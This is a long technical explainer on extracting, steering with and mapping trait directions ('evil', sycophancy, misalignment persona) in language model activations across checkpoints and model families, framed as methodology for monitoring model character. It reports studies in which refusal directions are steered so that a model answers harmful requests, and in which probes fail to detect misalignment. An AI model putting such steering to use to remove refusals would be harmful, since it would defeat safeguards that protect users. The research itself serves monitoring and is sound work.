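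The researchers then steered each checkpoint with its own direction on 20 new situations and measured how far the judge score rose. The typical length of an activation changes greatly during pretraining, so they scaled the dose to it:

h_new = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the mean length of the steered model's activations at the last prompt token. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. In OLMo-3's base checkpoints, c was 0.3 for humor and 0.5 for the other traits.

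Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the recipe can't find them in checkpoints that can't yet write coherent text. Steering toward evil reached nearly its full effect almost at once, while steering toward humor barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

To check whether any steering vector of this size would have the same effect, the researchers also steered with random directions and with directions computed after shuffling the response labels. The real directions had three to ten times the effect. The early onset is less surprising if traits help a model predict text. Anthropic makes this argument about emotions, since an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one.

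The base model's directions also worked after post-training, which had three stages in OLMo-3:

- Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check.

Directions from early in pretraining still steered the final instruct model, though directions from later checkpoints generally steered it more strongly. DPO weakened the effect most. SFT had already weakened it for impoliteness, but not for the other three traits.

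Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to confirm that directions appear as early as 0.22%. Directions already existed at that checkpoint, and early ones for most traits still steered the instruct model. The exception was evil, whose directions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruct model, so early directions do not always keep working after post-training.

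The curve for evil across Apertus's base checkpoints also combines results from two doses. The early checkpoints became incoherent at c = 0.5, so the researchers used c = 0.2 for checkpoints up to 4.2 trillion tokens and c = 0.5 for later ones. A larger effect at the later checkpoints could come from the larger dose.

### How a direction with a cosine of 0.3 can still steer

In OLMo-3, the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 (an angle of roughly 73 degrees) with the same trait's direction at the end of pretraining. This overlap is still far above chance, because random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions, a common size for such models, typically have a cosine of about 1/√4000 ≈ 0.016.

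The steering was also strong. With c = 0.5, an early direction whose cosine with the final direction is 0.3 moves the activation along the final direction by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of a typical activation's length. If only this component mattered and the response were linear, the early direction would have 30% of the final direction's effect. The other component, about 0.48 of a typical activation's length, is perpendicular to the final direction and may also contribute to the trait.

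The researchers extracted evil directions from the final OLMo-3 checkpoint using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The cosine between any two of these directions was below 0.5. Yet each direction raised the evil score on test prompts in all three formats, by an average of 12.8 points for descriptions, 9.9 for dialogues and 12.2 for stories. The increase was statistically significant in eight of the nine combinations of direction and format, the exception being the dialogue direction on stories. The final checkpoint therefore has several evil directions that work, and an early checkpoint's direction isn't wrong just because it has a low cosine with one of them.

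Changing the judge altered the trait directions much less than changing the prompts did. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, each trait's new direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one. Researchers who re-extract a direction at every checkpoint therefore need to keep the prompt format the same, or they may mistake a change of format for an effect of training.

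A trait label may come to cover different behavior during training, even if the prompts stay the same. As pretraining went on, the continuations that OLMo-3 wrote for "evil" contained more sadism, and those for "sycophantic" became less indirect. Apertus showed the same increase in sadism but not the decrease in indirectness. A direction re-extracted at a later checkpoint reflects such changes, while one reused from an earlier checkpoint still reflects the earlier mix of behaviors.

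### What successful steering does not establish

A steering test measures only how behavior changes, so it does not use the model's starting projection. Suppose training adds (5, 0) to every activation of a model and the later layers learn to compensate. On the direction (1, 0), a neutral score of 3 becomes 8. Adding (1, 0) can still change the text exactly as before, so a steering test would not reveal that the neutral score has shifted.

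The unit can also change unnoticed. If training triples the length of every activation, μ triples and so does the dose. The steering effect may stay the same while every projection is three times as large. Scaling by μ is sensible for comparing steering, but it hides a change in scale that matters when comparing projections. The researchers also chose new values of c for the instruct models, for example 0.55 instead of 0.5 for evil in OLMo-3, so the doses don't provide a fixed conversion rate between base and instruct models either.

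A direction that steers a model well may not be a good probe. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They ran Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model finetuned from it on the same texts and extracted a backtracking direction from each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

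The base model's direction induced backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither induced it in the base model. Although the base model's direction could steer the reasoning model, it was a poor probe for backtracking. Its readings were positive throughout the reasoning model's text, and Ward and colleagues found backtracking where the reading was low, as well as high readings without backtracking. They looked at case studies in a single reasoning model and suggest that the direction is one of several signals behind the behavior.

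Sadeghi and Becker found a more general separation between detecting and steering for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared a range of directions, from the plain difference of means to one adjusted for how activations vary. The best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering it in every model, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A direction chosen for its steering effect, as in the usual persona-vector method, may therefore not be the best one for detecting the trait, even before further training changes the model.

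### When post-training changes the direction itself

Whether a fixed direction survives post-training depends on what it represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an SFT version and an instruct version in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They extracted one direction from true and false statements and another, meant to represent refusal, from harmful and harmless requests.

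The truthfulness direction hardly changed between the base model and the instruct model. Du and colleagues used it as a probe on six datasets of statements, fitting it on five and testing it on the sixth. The base model's probe was 80.9% to 98.9% accurate on the instruct model's activations, always within 4 percentage points of the instruct model's own probe. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, so the boundary between true and false statements also seems to have stayed roughly in place. The base model's direction steered the instruct model's true-or-false answers as effectively as the instruct model's own direction.

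For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of its two descendants, the SFT and instruct models. Adding a refusal direction to the instruct model should make it decline harmless requests that it normally answers. Its own direction made it decline 100% of them and the SFT model's direction 98%, but the base model's direction only 8%. Adding the base direction to the SFT model still made it decline 85%. Removing the base direction from either descendant hardly changed its refusal of harmful requests.

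One likely reason is that the same extraction method measures different things in the two models. The instruct model refused 98% of the harmful requests, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests is also the difference between refusing and answering. The base model refused only 21%, so its direction may mostly separate the topics of the requests. A fixed direction would then measure along the wrong axis, while extracting a new direction from each checkpoint would mean comparing a topic score in one with a refusal score in the other. Character traits that post-training targets directly could have the same problem.

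### A direction shared by Qwen2.5 base and instruct models

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared misalignment directions in the Qwen2.5 family, mainly at 32 billion parameters. Each direction was the mean activation on misaligned responses minus the mean on aligned ones. The cosine similarity between the base and instruct models' directions was about 0.80, but it fell to about 0.31 after whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

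Whitening can greatly reduce the cosine between two directions when the same coordinate dominates both. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. If activations vary ten times as much in the first coordinate as in the other two, whitening divides that coordinate by 10, giving (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5. A high raw cosine can therefore come from a coordinate that is large in everything the model computes. The value of 0.31 still indicates a shared component, but a much smaller one than 0.80 suggests.

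The base model could represent the distinction without acting on it. A classifier in its activation space separated misaligned from aligned responses with an AUROC of about 0.89. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the test with four other finetuning runs, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.93. Steering the base model along the direction mostly made its text incoherent. This is the reverse of the backtracking case, where a direction steered the reasoning model but worked poorly as a probe. Whether a direction steers a model therefore doesn't establish whether it can be used as a readout.

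Directions from models finetuned on different kinds of data (code, medical advice, financial advice and sports advice) had small whitened cosines with each other.

| Pair of datasets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

The financial and sports directions had a raw cosine of 0.57, which shows again how much of an apparent agreement whitening can remove.

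Noise in the extraction does not explain the low values. Each direction came from only 38 to 177 misaligned responses, so the researchers repeatedly split the responses in half and compared the two resulting directions. After the usual correction for the smaller size of the halves, the reliability was about 0.98. This test misses variation between training runs, because both halves come from the same trained model. When the researchers trained several models on the code data with different random seeds, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The cosine between the code and medical directions ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 across these runs.

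Variation between runs is therefore much larger than extraction noise, but too small to account for cosines of 0.3 and below. The run-to-run figures cover only the code data, and all the models belong to one family. A misalignment direction from one finetuned model can be a poor measure of misalignment in another, even when both are misaligned and were finetuned from the same parent, so a low score on that direction would not show that the second model is safe.

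### A procedure for comparing two checkpoints

These results suggest a set of checks for anyone who wants to compare a parent with its child:

1. Run both checkpoints over the same texts and record activations at the same layer and token positions. Include texts with known low and high levels of the trait.
2. Extract a direction from each checkpoint with the same prompts, judge and filter. Repeat this several times with different subsets of prompts and responses.
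3. Compare the cosine between the two checkpoints with the cosines between repeated extractions from one checkpoint, both raw and whitened.
4. Score both checkpoints on both directions, as in the table of three children.
5. Have each checkpoint answer new neutral prompts, score the activations and let a judge or human raters measure the trait in the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

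Step 3 is the same noise check as in the comparison of English and Swahili. If repeated extractions have an average cosine of 0.95 with each other in the parent and 0.90 in the child, noise can't explain a cosine of 0.60 between parent and child. In that case, training has changed the direction, or at least what the extraction prompts pick out.

If the directions agree, the texts with known levels can show whether the scale's unit or zero point has changed, just as shared texts do for two unrelated models. Suppose two of these texts project to 2 and 8 in the parent and to 12 and 24 in the child, and the checkpoints' own neutral answers project to 5 in the parent and 18 in the child. The raw score has risen by 13 points, but both sets of answers lie halfway between the two texts, so there is no sign that the trait has changed. The ratings from step 5 can test that conclusion.

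If the directions disagree, the fourth step shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. If scores rise on both directions and the judged trait also rises, that is good evidence of a real change. If scores rise only on the new direction and behavior confirms the rise, that suggests the fixed direction no longer measures the trait well. If behavior is unchanged and only the scores on each model's own direction differ, as in child 2, the difference comes from the new direction.

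It also helps to have a control checkpoint, finetuned in the same way on data unrelated to the trait. In one group of Drake and Eberstadt's models, projections onto the misalignment direction rose by about 8 units after finetuning on flawed code and by less than half a unit after finetuning on sound code. Some of that difference was expected, because the direction came from models finetuned on the flawed code. In another group, trained by a different method, activations moved slightly against the direction, by similar amounts for both kinds of data. Neither kind made these models noticeably misaligned, so without the control one might have read the lower score as an improvement in character.

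### Comparing successive releases

Developers have begun to use internal readouts in the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include evaluations from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Its later system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists emotion probes as a way to assess the model's welfare, alongside self-reports and behavior.

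*Emotion Probes*, a web page of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes a direct comparison between releases. Anthropic used 450 questions about the model's own circumstances and applied the probes to activations recorded just before the response. According to the notes, Mythos Preview represented its circumstances less negatively than earlier models. It was also the only model with significantly more positive readings on these questions than on messages from distressed users.

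The second result is easier to defend than the first because it compares two kinds of prompt within each model. Any constant offset cancels, and a change of unit cannot reverse the sign of the difference. The result still requires the probes to measure the same emotions in every release. Saying that one release is less negative than another also requires a common zero, and saying by how much requires a common unit. The notes are also not fully consistent about this result, since their description of its figure mentions negative joy readings on the questions about the model's circumstances.

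Successive releases of a product may also come from separate pretraining runs. The releases then don't share activation coordinates, even if their names are similar, so the old probes can't be applied to the later release without a map between the two. New probes would avoid that problem, but their readings could differ between releases for the same reason as in child 2. According to the notes, Anthropic treats agreement between probes, behavior and self-reports as modest evidence that all three track something real. Such agreement within each release supports the axis its probes measure, but it doesn't show that the two releases' readings are on the same scale.

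## Mapping a trait direction from one model family to another

Models from separate training runs do not share coordinates, so researchers have to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama to use it in Qwen. They do this with a map between the two activation spaces, fitted on both models' activations for the same texts. Mapped directions often still work in the new model, which is evidence that the two models share an axis. But fitting the map also removes some of the differences in trait level that a comparison of character is supposed to find.

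### Fitting a map on shared texts

To predict model B's activations from model A's, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run both models over the same texts, for example several thousand sentences from Wikipedia.
2. Record one activation per text in each model, usually at the last token. The models may split a text into different tokens, but each still has a last one, so the activations form pairs.
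3. Find the matrix M and the vector b that best predict B's activations from A's:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

A function that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant is called affine. The matrix M has a row for each of B's dimensions and a column for each of A's, so the models can differ in size. The constant b is the intercept.

Least squares chooses M and b to make the total squared prediction error as small as possible. M can have more than ten million entries, so least squares may also fit accidents of the sample. Ridge regression therefore adds its usual penalty on large entries:

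minimize Σ ‖h_B − M·h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The sum runs over the texts, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researcher tries several values of α and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on texts left out of the fit.

The Procrustes method allows only a rotation, possibly with a reflection. It subtracts each model's mean activation and then finds the rotation that brings the paired activations closest together. If the activation spaces differ in dimension, it matches the smaller space to part of the larger one. A rotation can't stretch one coordinate relative to another, so the method usually fits less closely than ridge regression. It is still a natural choice because, in a transformer that normalizes before each block, the weights can be adjusted to cancel a rotation of the activations but generally not such a stretch.

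### One direction, two rules

A trait direction can be used to steer a model or to score its activations, and each use needs a different rule for mapping the direction to another model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used both rules in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, and Sadeghi and Becker derive them in a few lines.

For steering, suppose that an experimenter adds a vector δ to A's activation. The predicted activation of B then changes by

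M·(h_A + δ) + b − (M·h_A + b) = M·δ

The intercept cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through M alone.

A probe w gives an activation in A the score w · h_A. To get this score from B's activations, the researcher fits a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N·h_B + c, and substitutes it:

w · h_A ≈ w · (N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀ·w) · h_B + w · c

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀ·w, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (N with its rows and columns exchanged). Its scores also include a constant, w · c, which raises or lowers them all equally.

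The two rules differ because shifts and weights scale in opposite directions when units change. If A uses meters for a coordinate and B uses centimeters, a shift along that coordinate has to be 100 times as large in B, while the weight on it has to be one hundredth as large to give the same score.

For example, let A's direction be (1, 1), and let an activation (x, y) in A correspond to (x + 5, 10y) in B. The steering rule turns (1, 1) into (1, 10). The reverse map takes (p, q) in B to (p − 5, q/10) in A, so the probe rule gives (1, 0.1) with a constant of −5. Here are two texts, scored with plain dot products:

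| | Activation in A | Score in A | Activation in B | Score in B on (1, 0.1) | Score in B on (1, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (3, 4) | 7 | (8, 40) | 12 | 408 |
| Text 2 | (6, 2) | 8 | (11, 20) | 13 | 211 |

The probe (1, 0.1) ranks the texts as A does, and adding the constant −5 to its scores recovers A's scores exactly. Scoring with the steering direction (1, 10) reverses the ranking. If the map is a rotation, the two rules give the same direction, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose, so transposing the inverse gives back the original rotation.

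### Truthfulness and sentiment in three model families

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, mapping directions from each model to each of the others. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts, consisting of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences and the first half of each. This fitting data included none of the texts that define the two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. The truthfulness texts were TruthfulQA benchmark questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and the sentiment texts were positive and negative Yelp reviews.

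The study compares each carried direction with the receiving model's own:

probe performance kept = (AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of own probe − 0.5)

steering effect kept = effect of carried direction / effect of own direction

For example, if B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the carried probe has 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.46, or 87%, of the performance above chance. The steering effect is the change in how strongly the model favors true answers over false ones, or positive words over negative ones. Since stronger steering usually has a larger effect, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

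| Carried from → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept a smaller share in all 12 cases except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By that standard, only three cases had a clear result. Truthfulness from Llama to Gemma carried over for probing but not for steering, and sentiment carried over for both from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine were inconclusive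 because their steering figures fell between 50% and 80%.

AUROC also exaggerates the gap between probing and steering, because the receiving models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, close to the maximum. A probe in that range can lose a third of its separation (the distance between the two groups' mean scores in standard deviations) and still keep about 85% of the amount by which its AUROC exceeds chance. Measured by separation, the carried probes kept 65–79%, and steering kept less than they did in 9 of the 12 cases. The 12 cases are not independent, since they all come from the same three models.

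Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which accounted for 48–70% of the variance in activations on new neutral texts but only 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Using the right rule mattered much more. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the share of performance the probes kept fell to between −10% and 17%. For probes, the Procrustes rotation did about as well as ridge regression in ten cases. In the other two, where sentiment probes were carried into Gemma, the rotation kept 57% and 76% of performance, while ridge regression kept 86% and 91%.

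The high figures for probes do not apply directly to persona vectors. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted their probes for how activations vary within each group, whereas a persona vector is a plain difference of means. In Gemma, the plain difference was a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Mapping a weak direction into another model does not improve it, and the plain difference reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 when mapped into Llama and Qwen with the probe rule.

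A direction mapped from another model can steer the receiving model even when it is nearly orthogonal to that model's own direction. The sentiment directions mapped into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own difference-of-means direction, but they had about 70% of that direction's steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker think this is probably because most of the length of Gemma's own direction is unrelated to sentiment. A low cosine after mapping is therefore weak evidence that two models lack a common axis.

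### Properties of a text and properties of a model

Truthfulness and sentiment in this study are properties of the text, not character traits of the models. Both models have the same labels because whether an answer is false or a review is negative doesn't depend on which model reads it. The experiment tests whether both models can detect these properties, not which model is more truthful or cheerful.

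Sadeghi and Becker also tested a third concept, "unknown", which depends more on the model. Each model answered 4,000 factual questions six times, and a question counted as unknown if none of its answers was correct. Probes carried over from another model kept 89–96% of their above-chance performance at recognizing such questions in the receiving model. On questions the receiving model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, carried steering directions produced 30–79% of the increase in "I don't know" answers that the model's own direction produced.

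Two models can fail on different questions, so this task is closer to comparing models than sorting reviews is. But the AUROC could be just as high if one model could answer far fewer questions correctly than the other, so it doesn't show that the probe can compare how many questions the two models can answer.

### What happened to sycophancy

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) transferred trait directions between model families, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The eleven concepts tested included sycophancy, corrigibility, hallucination, refusal and fear. For seven of them, the models answered two-choice questions in which one choice matched the trait, and success meant a higher probability of the matching choice.

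Steering had a large effect on corrigibility, raising the probability of the matching choice in Llama 2 from 63.8% to 91.2% with the model's own direction and to 91.4% with a direction mapped from either of the other models. For sycophancy, the probability was 69.2% without steering, 70.1% with Llama 2's own direction, and 70.0% and 70.2% with the mapped directions. The largest rise in sycophancy in any of the three models was 3.2 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini rated open answers from 0 to 10, steering never changed the sycophancy rating by more than 0.24 points and lowered it more often than it raised it. The mapped directions matched the models' own on sycophancy largely because none of them had much effect.

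The close match for corrigibility has another possible explanation. In their main test, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same contrasting texts from which they extracted the direction. A map with enough free entries can match every one of those activations exactly. If it does, it also matches their averages:

M·(mean of A with trait − mean of A without) = mean of B with trait − mean of B without

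The carried direction is then B's own direction, even if the models have nothing else in common. Fitting the map on other texts avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues report that maps fitted on one concept's texts could also carry other concepts' directions, which is better evidence of shared structure.

### Transfer between sizes of one family

Other researchers worked within a single family, where training data and tokens are usually the same and transfer should be easier. The stitching study by Chen and colleagues trained the forward and reverse maps together and penalized them when one did not undo the other. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, mostly used directions from a small Gemma model to steer a larger one. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map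 on the unembeddings of 100,000 tokens that both models use, rather than on activations. A token's unembedding is the vector a model uses to score it as a possible next token.

| Study | Models | Directions carried | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 | Steering for 11 concepts, including sycophancy and corrigibility | Probability of the matching choice; ratings and classification of open answers |
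| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 models | Probes for 8 classification tasks; steering toward another language | Accuracy; share of answers in the intended language |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Steering for refusal and various multiple-choice behaviors | Harmlessness ratings; agreement with direct steering |
| Lee and colleagues | Sizes of Llama 3 and of GPT-2 | Steering for seven behaviors, including sycophancy and corrigibility; steering against toxicity | Probability of the matching choice; toxicity scores |

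In most of Lee and colleagues' tests, directions mapped from another model changed behavior much as the target model's own directions did. In Bello and colleagues' study, using a refusal direction from the 2B model made the 9B model answer harmful requests about as readily as using its own did.

Their multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model once with its own direction and once with a carried one, then correlated the two sets of answers across questions. The correlations were high, but weak steering would give a high correlation even if the carried direction did not work, because the two sets are identical without steering. They also added the intercept to the carried direction, although it should cancel. In the numerical example, this turns (1, 1) into (6, 10) instead of (1, 10), and turns the opposite direction, (−1, −1), into (4, −10),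 which is not the opposite of (6, 10).

A mapping that works well for one direction may work poorly for another. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Gemma models, mapped directions for response language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages. They also found that structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred consistently, while semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either well or badly. Character traits are probably more like the semantic features, so success with one trait would be weak evidence that another will transfer. Bello and colleagues mention a concurrent study that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

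### One rotation for thousands of words

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested how well a rotation alone can map directions from one model to another, using directions for single words instead of traits. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They started from the word's unembedding and traced it back to that layer with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect the last layer.

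The main test used 17 base models from five families, in 56 ordered pairs. Murphy and Brostow fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering a model toward "dog" should make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they measured how steering changed the probabilities of 2,499 other words. At middle layers, the changes from a vector carried over by rotation had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those from the receiving model's own vector. At late layers, the correlation was 0.72. Unrestricted linear maps reached 0.85 at middle layers and 0.78 at late layers.

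Murphy and Brostow summarize this by saying that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering. That figure is the ratio of the two correlations. It does not compare a carried vector's effect with that of the receiving model's own vector. In their tests between language models and image classifiers trained without text, rotations had 84–85% of the effect of the best linear map but only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

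Given these results, a rotation is a reasonable first map to try between language models. The results are less informative about character, because the main tests used base models instead of assistants. A direction for "dog" also starts from a single output word, but there is no single word that a sycophantic model is more likely to write.

### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola's Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) is one explanation for why such maps work. The hypothesis is that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, converge toward the same statistical model of reality. If this is right, representations should become more similar as models get larger, and a simple map could connect them.

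Murphy and Brostow found some support for this. For 1,456 words, they calculated how similar each word's direction was to every other word's, then compared the results across 207 pairs of language models from different families. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same pattern of similarities, late layers averaged 0.78. Shuffling the words reduced the average to 0.002.

Other results in the same study count against a simple version of the hypothesis. Agreement between language models rose with size up to about one billion parameters, then leveled off. A large part of the agreement also did not depend on the trained layers. It was still 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow replaced those layers with random ones in ten models and kept the trained unembeddings.

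Two models can represent the world similarly but use those representations differently. The clearest example is image models trained without labels. Their activations resembled those of language models, but the directions that affected their outputs did not. On a measure of shared nearest neighbors, these models scored 0.140, below the 0.174 for models with random layers, and larger models scored lower.

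Models in the same family don't always converge either. Lee and colleagues found that the relative positions of token embeddings were similar across sizes of GPT-2 but much less similar across sizes of Gemma 2.

Even complete convergence between two models' representations would establish only that they share trait directions. The models could represent flattery in exactly the same way and still differ in how much they flatter.

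### How the intercept hides a difference in character

Suppose a researcher wants to score B on A's sycophancy direction w, using the reverse map h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Least squares chooses the intercept so that the prediction errors average zero over the fitting texts:

c = mean(h_A) − N·mean(h_B)

Ridge regression gives the same formula, since its penalty applies only to the matrix. B's average mapped score on the fitting texts is then

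w · (N·mean(h_B) + c) = w · mean(h_A)

This is A's own average score, whatever B's character is. If the researcher maps ten models into A's space this way, all ten get the same average on those texts.

For example, let B be a copy of A that scores 2 units higher on sycophancy for every text. On three texts used to fit the regression, A scores 1, 2 and 3, and B scores 3, 4 and 5. The fitted regression subtracts 2 from B's scores, so B's mapped scores are 1, 2 and 3, the same as A's. The intercept has removed the difference in character. The slope can also remove a difference in strength. If B had scored 2, 4 and 6, the regression would have halved its scores, and the mapped scores would again be 1, 2 and 3.

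Leaving out the intercept, as Huang and colleagues did, does not reliably prevent this. If one of B's coordinates is 100 on every text, a weight of −0.02 on that coordinate subtracts 2 from every score, just as an intercept of −2 would. Procrustes fits no intercept, but it subtracts both models' means before finding the rotation. If the researcher also measures scores from those means, both models again average zero on the fitting texts. A rotation doesn't match the units either, so differences in activation length between the models remain.

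Regression converts the unit, but it also compresses the scale when the fit is imperfect. If the mapped scores explain a share R² of the variance in A's scores, a text that is 10 units above average in A will, on average, be only R² × 10 units above average in the mapped scores. With an R² of 0.5, that is 5 units. A's own scores are not compressed, so B would look less extreme than A even if both models responded equally. If the maps for several models differ in how well they fit, a ranking of the models by mapped score would partly reflect those differences in fit.

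The usual tests of transfer cannot detect any of these problems. AUROC does not depend on the unit or zero of the scores, so Sadeghi and Becker could leave out the constant w · c. For steering, they scaled the mapped direction to length one and chose the steering strength separately in each model, so those results do not depend on a common unit or zero either.

The reverse map also shows that a mapped score estimates the score A would get from reading the same text. If that estimate were perfect, the researcher could run A on the text and ignore B. Anything particular to B has to appear as prediction error, along with errors from the map itself.

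Some differences in character can still show up there. For example, B, the copy of A with the constant lean of 2, might also react more strongly than A when a user asks for praise. If A scores 4 on such a prompt and B scores 9, B's score becomes 7 after mapping. The remaining gap of 3 means that B moved further from its usual state than A did. It doesn't show which model is more sycophantic on ordinary text, because the intercept has removed that difference.

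Even this comparison requires the map to work on prompts unlike the texts it was fitted on, and Sadeghi and Becker's maps fit much worse on their truthfulness and sentiment texts. One could test the map on prompts that resemble requests for praise but on which human raters find the two models equally sycophantic. If B's mapped scores are 3 units above A's on those prompts too, the gap probably comes from an error in the map.

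## Comparing models by their similarity to shared reference items

A researcher can also compare two models without fitting a map between them. The researcher gives both models the same reference items, such as a fixed list of texts, and describes each activation by its similarity to the activations those items produce in the same model. Because the items are shared, these descriptions can be compared across models whose coordinates don't correspond.

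### From coordinates to similarities

The idea comes from Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. For n reference items with activations r₁ to r_n, the relative representation of an activation h is

rel(h) = (sim(h, r₁), sim(h, r₂), …, sim(h, r_n))

The function sim is usually the cosine similarity. With 300 reference items, the result has 300 numbers whether the model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions or 5,120.

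Suppose model A's activations have two dimensions and model B's have three. B's activations are A's, scaled by 10 and rotated into a plane of the larger space, so (p, q) in A becomes (0, −10q, 10p) in B. Both models read a reply that praises a bad poem, then three reference items.

| | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine with the reply in A | Cosine with the reply in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
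| Reply | (3, 4) | (0, −40, 30) | | |
| Weather report | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Apology | (0, 2) | (0, −20, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Compliment | (4, 3) | (0, −30, 40) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The reply's relative representation is (0.60, 0.80, 0.96) in both models, and the researcher didn't need to know how the two spaces relate.

Rotating or scaling a model's activations doesn't change the cosines, but adding a constant offset does. If every activation in B had 100 in its first coordinate instead of 0, the three cosines would be 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99. Subtracting each model's mean activation on the reference items before computing the cosines removes the effect of the offset.

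Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two systems of word vectors trained on different data. They used 300 random words as reference items and compared about 20,000 words that both systems contain. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative representations. With the relative representations, a word's closest match in the other system was usually the word itself. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which presents the method again, stresses that it requires knowing which item in one model matches which item in the other.

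### Ten directions in five model families

A trait direction is also a vector, so it too has similarities to the reference items. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, used this to carry directions into a model for which they had extracted none. They worked with instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, treating one as the held-out model and the others as sources:

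1. Every model reads 300 reference prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks. The researchers record the activation at the last token, subtract the model's mean over the 300 prompts and scale each result to length one. These vectors are the rows of a matrix R.
2. In each source model, they extract a direction v from 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, by difference of means, and scale it to length one.
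3. The product R·v gives the direction's similarity to each of the 300 reference prompts.
4. They average these lists over the source models and scale the result to length one, which gives a shared direction c.
5. In the held-out model, they rebuild a direction as a weighted sum of that model's own reference activations, Rᵀ·c. A prompt with a high value in c gets a large weight.

Step 5 doesn't exactly undo step 3, because the rebuilt direction leans toward whatever the reference items have most in common. For example, with reference vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (1, 1) has similarities (1, 1, 1), and the weighted sum of the reference vectors is (2, 1).

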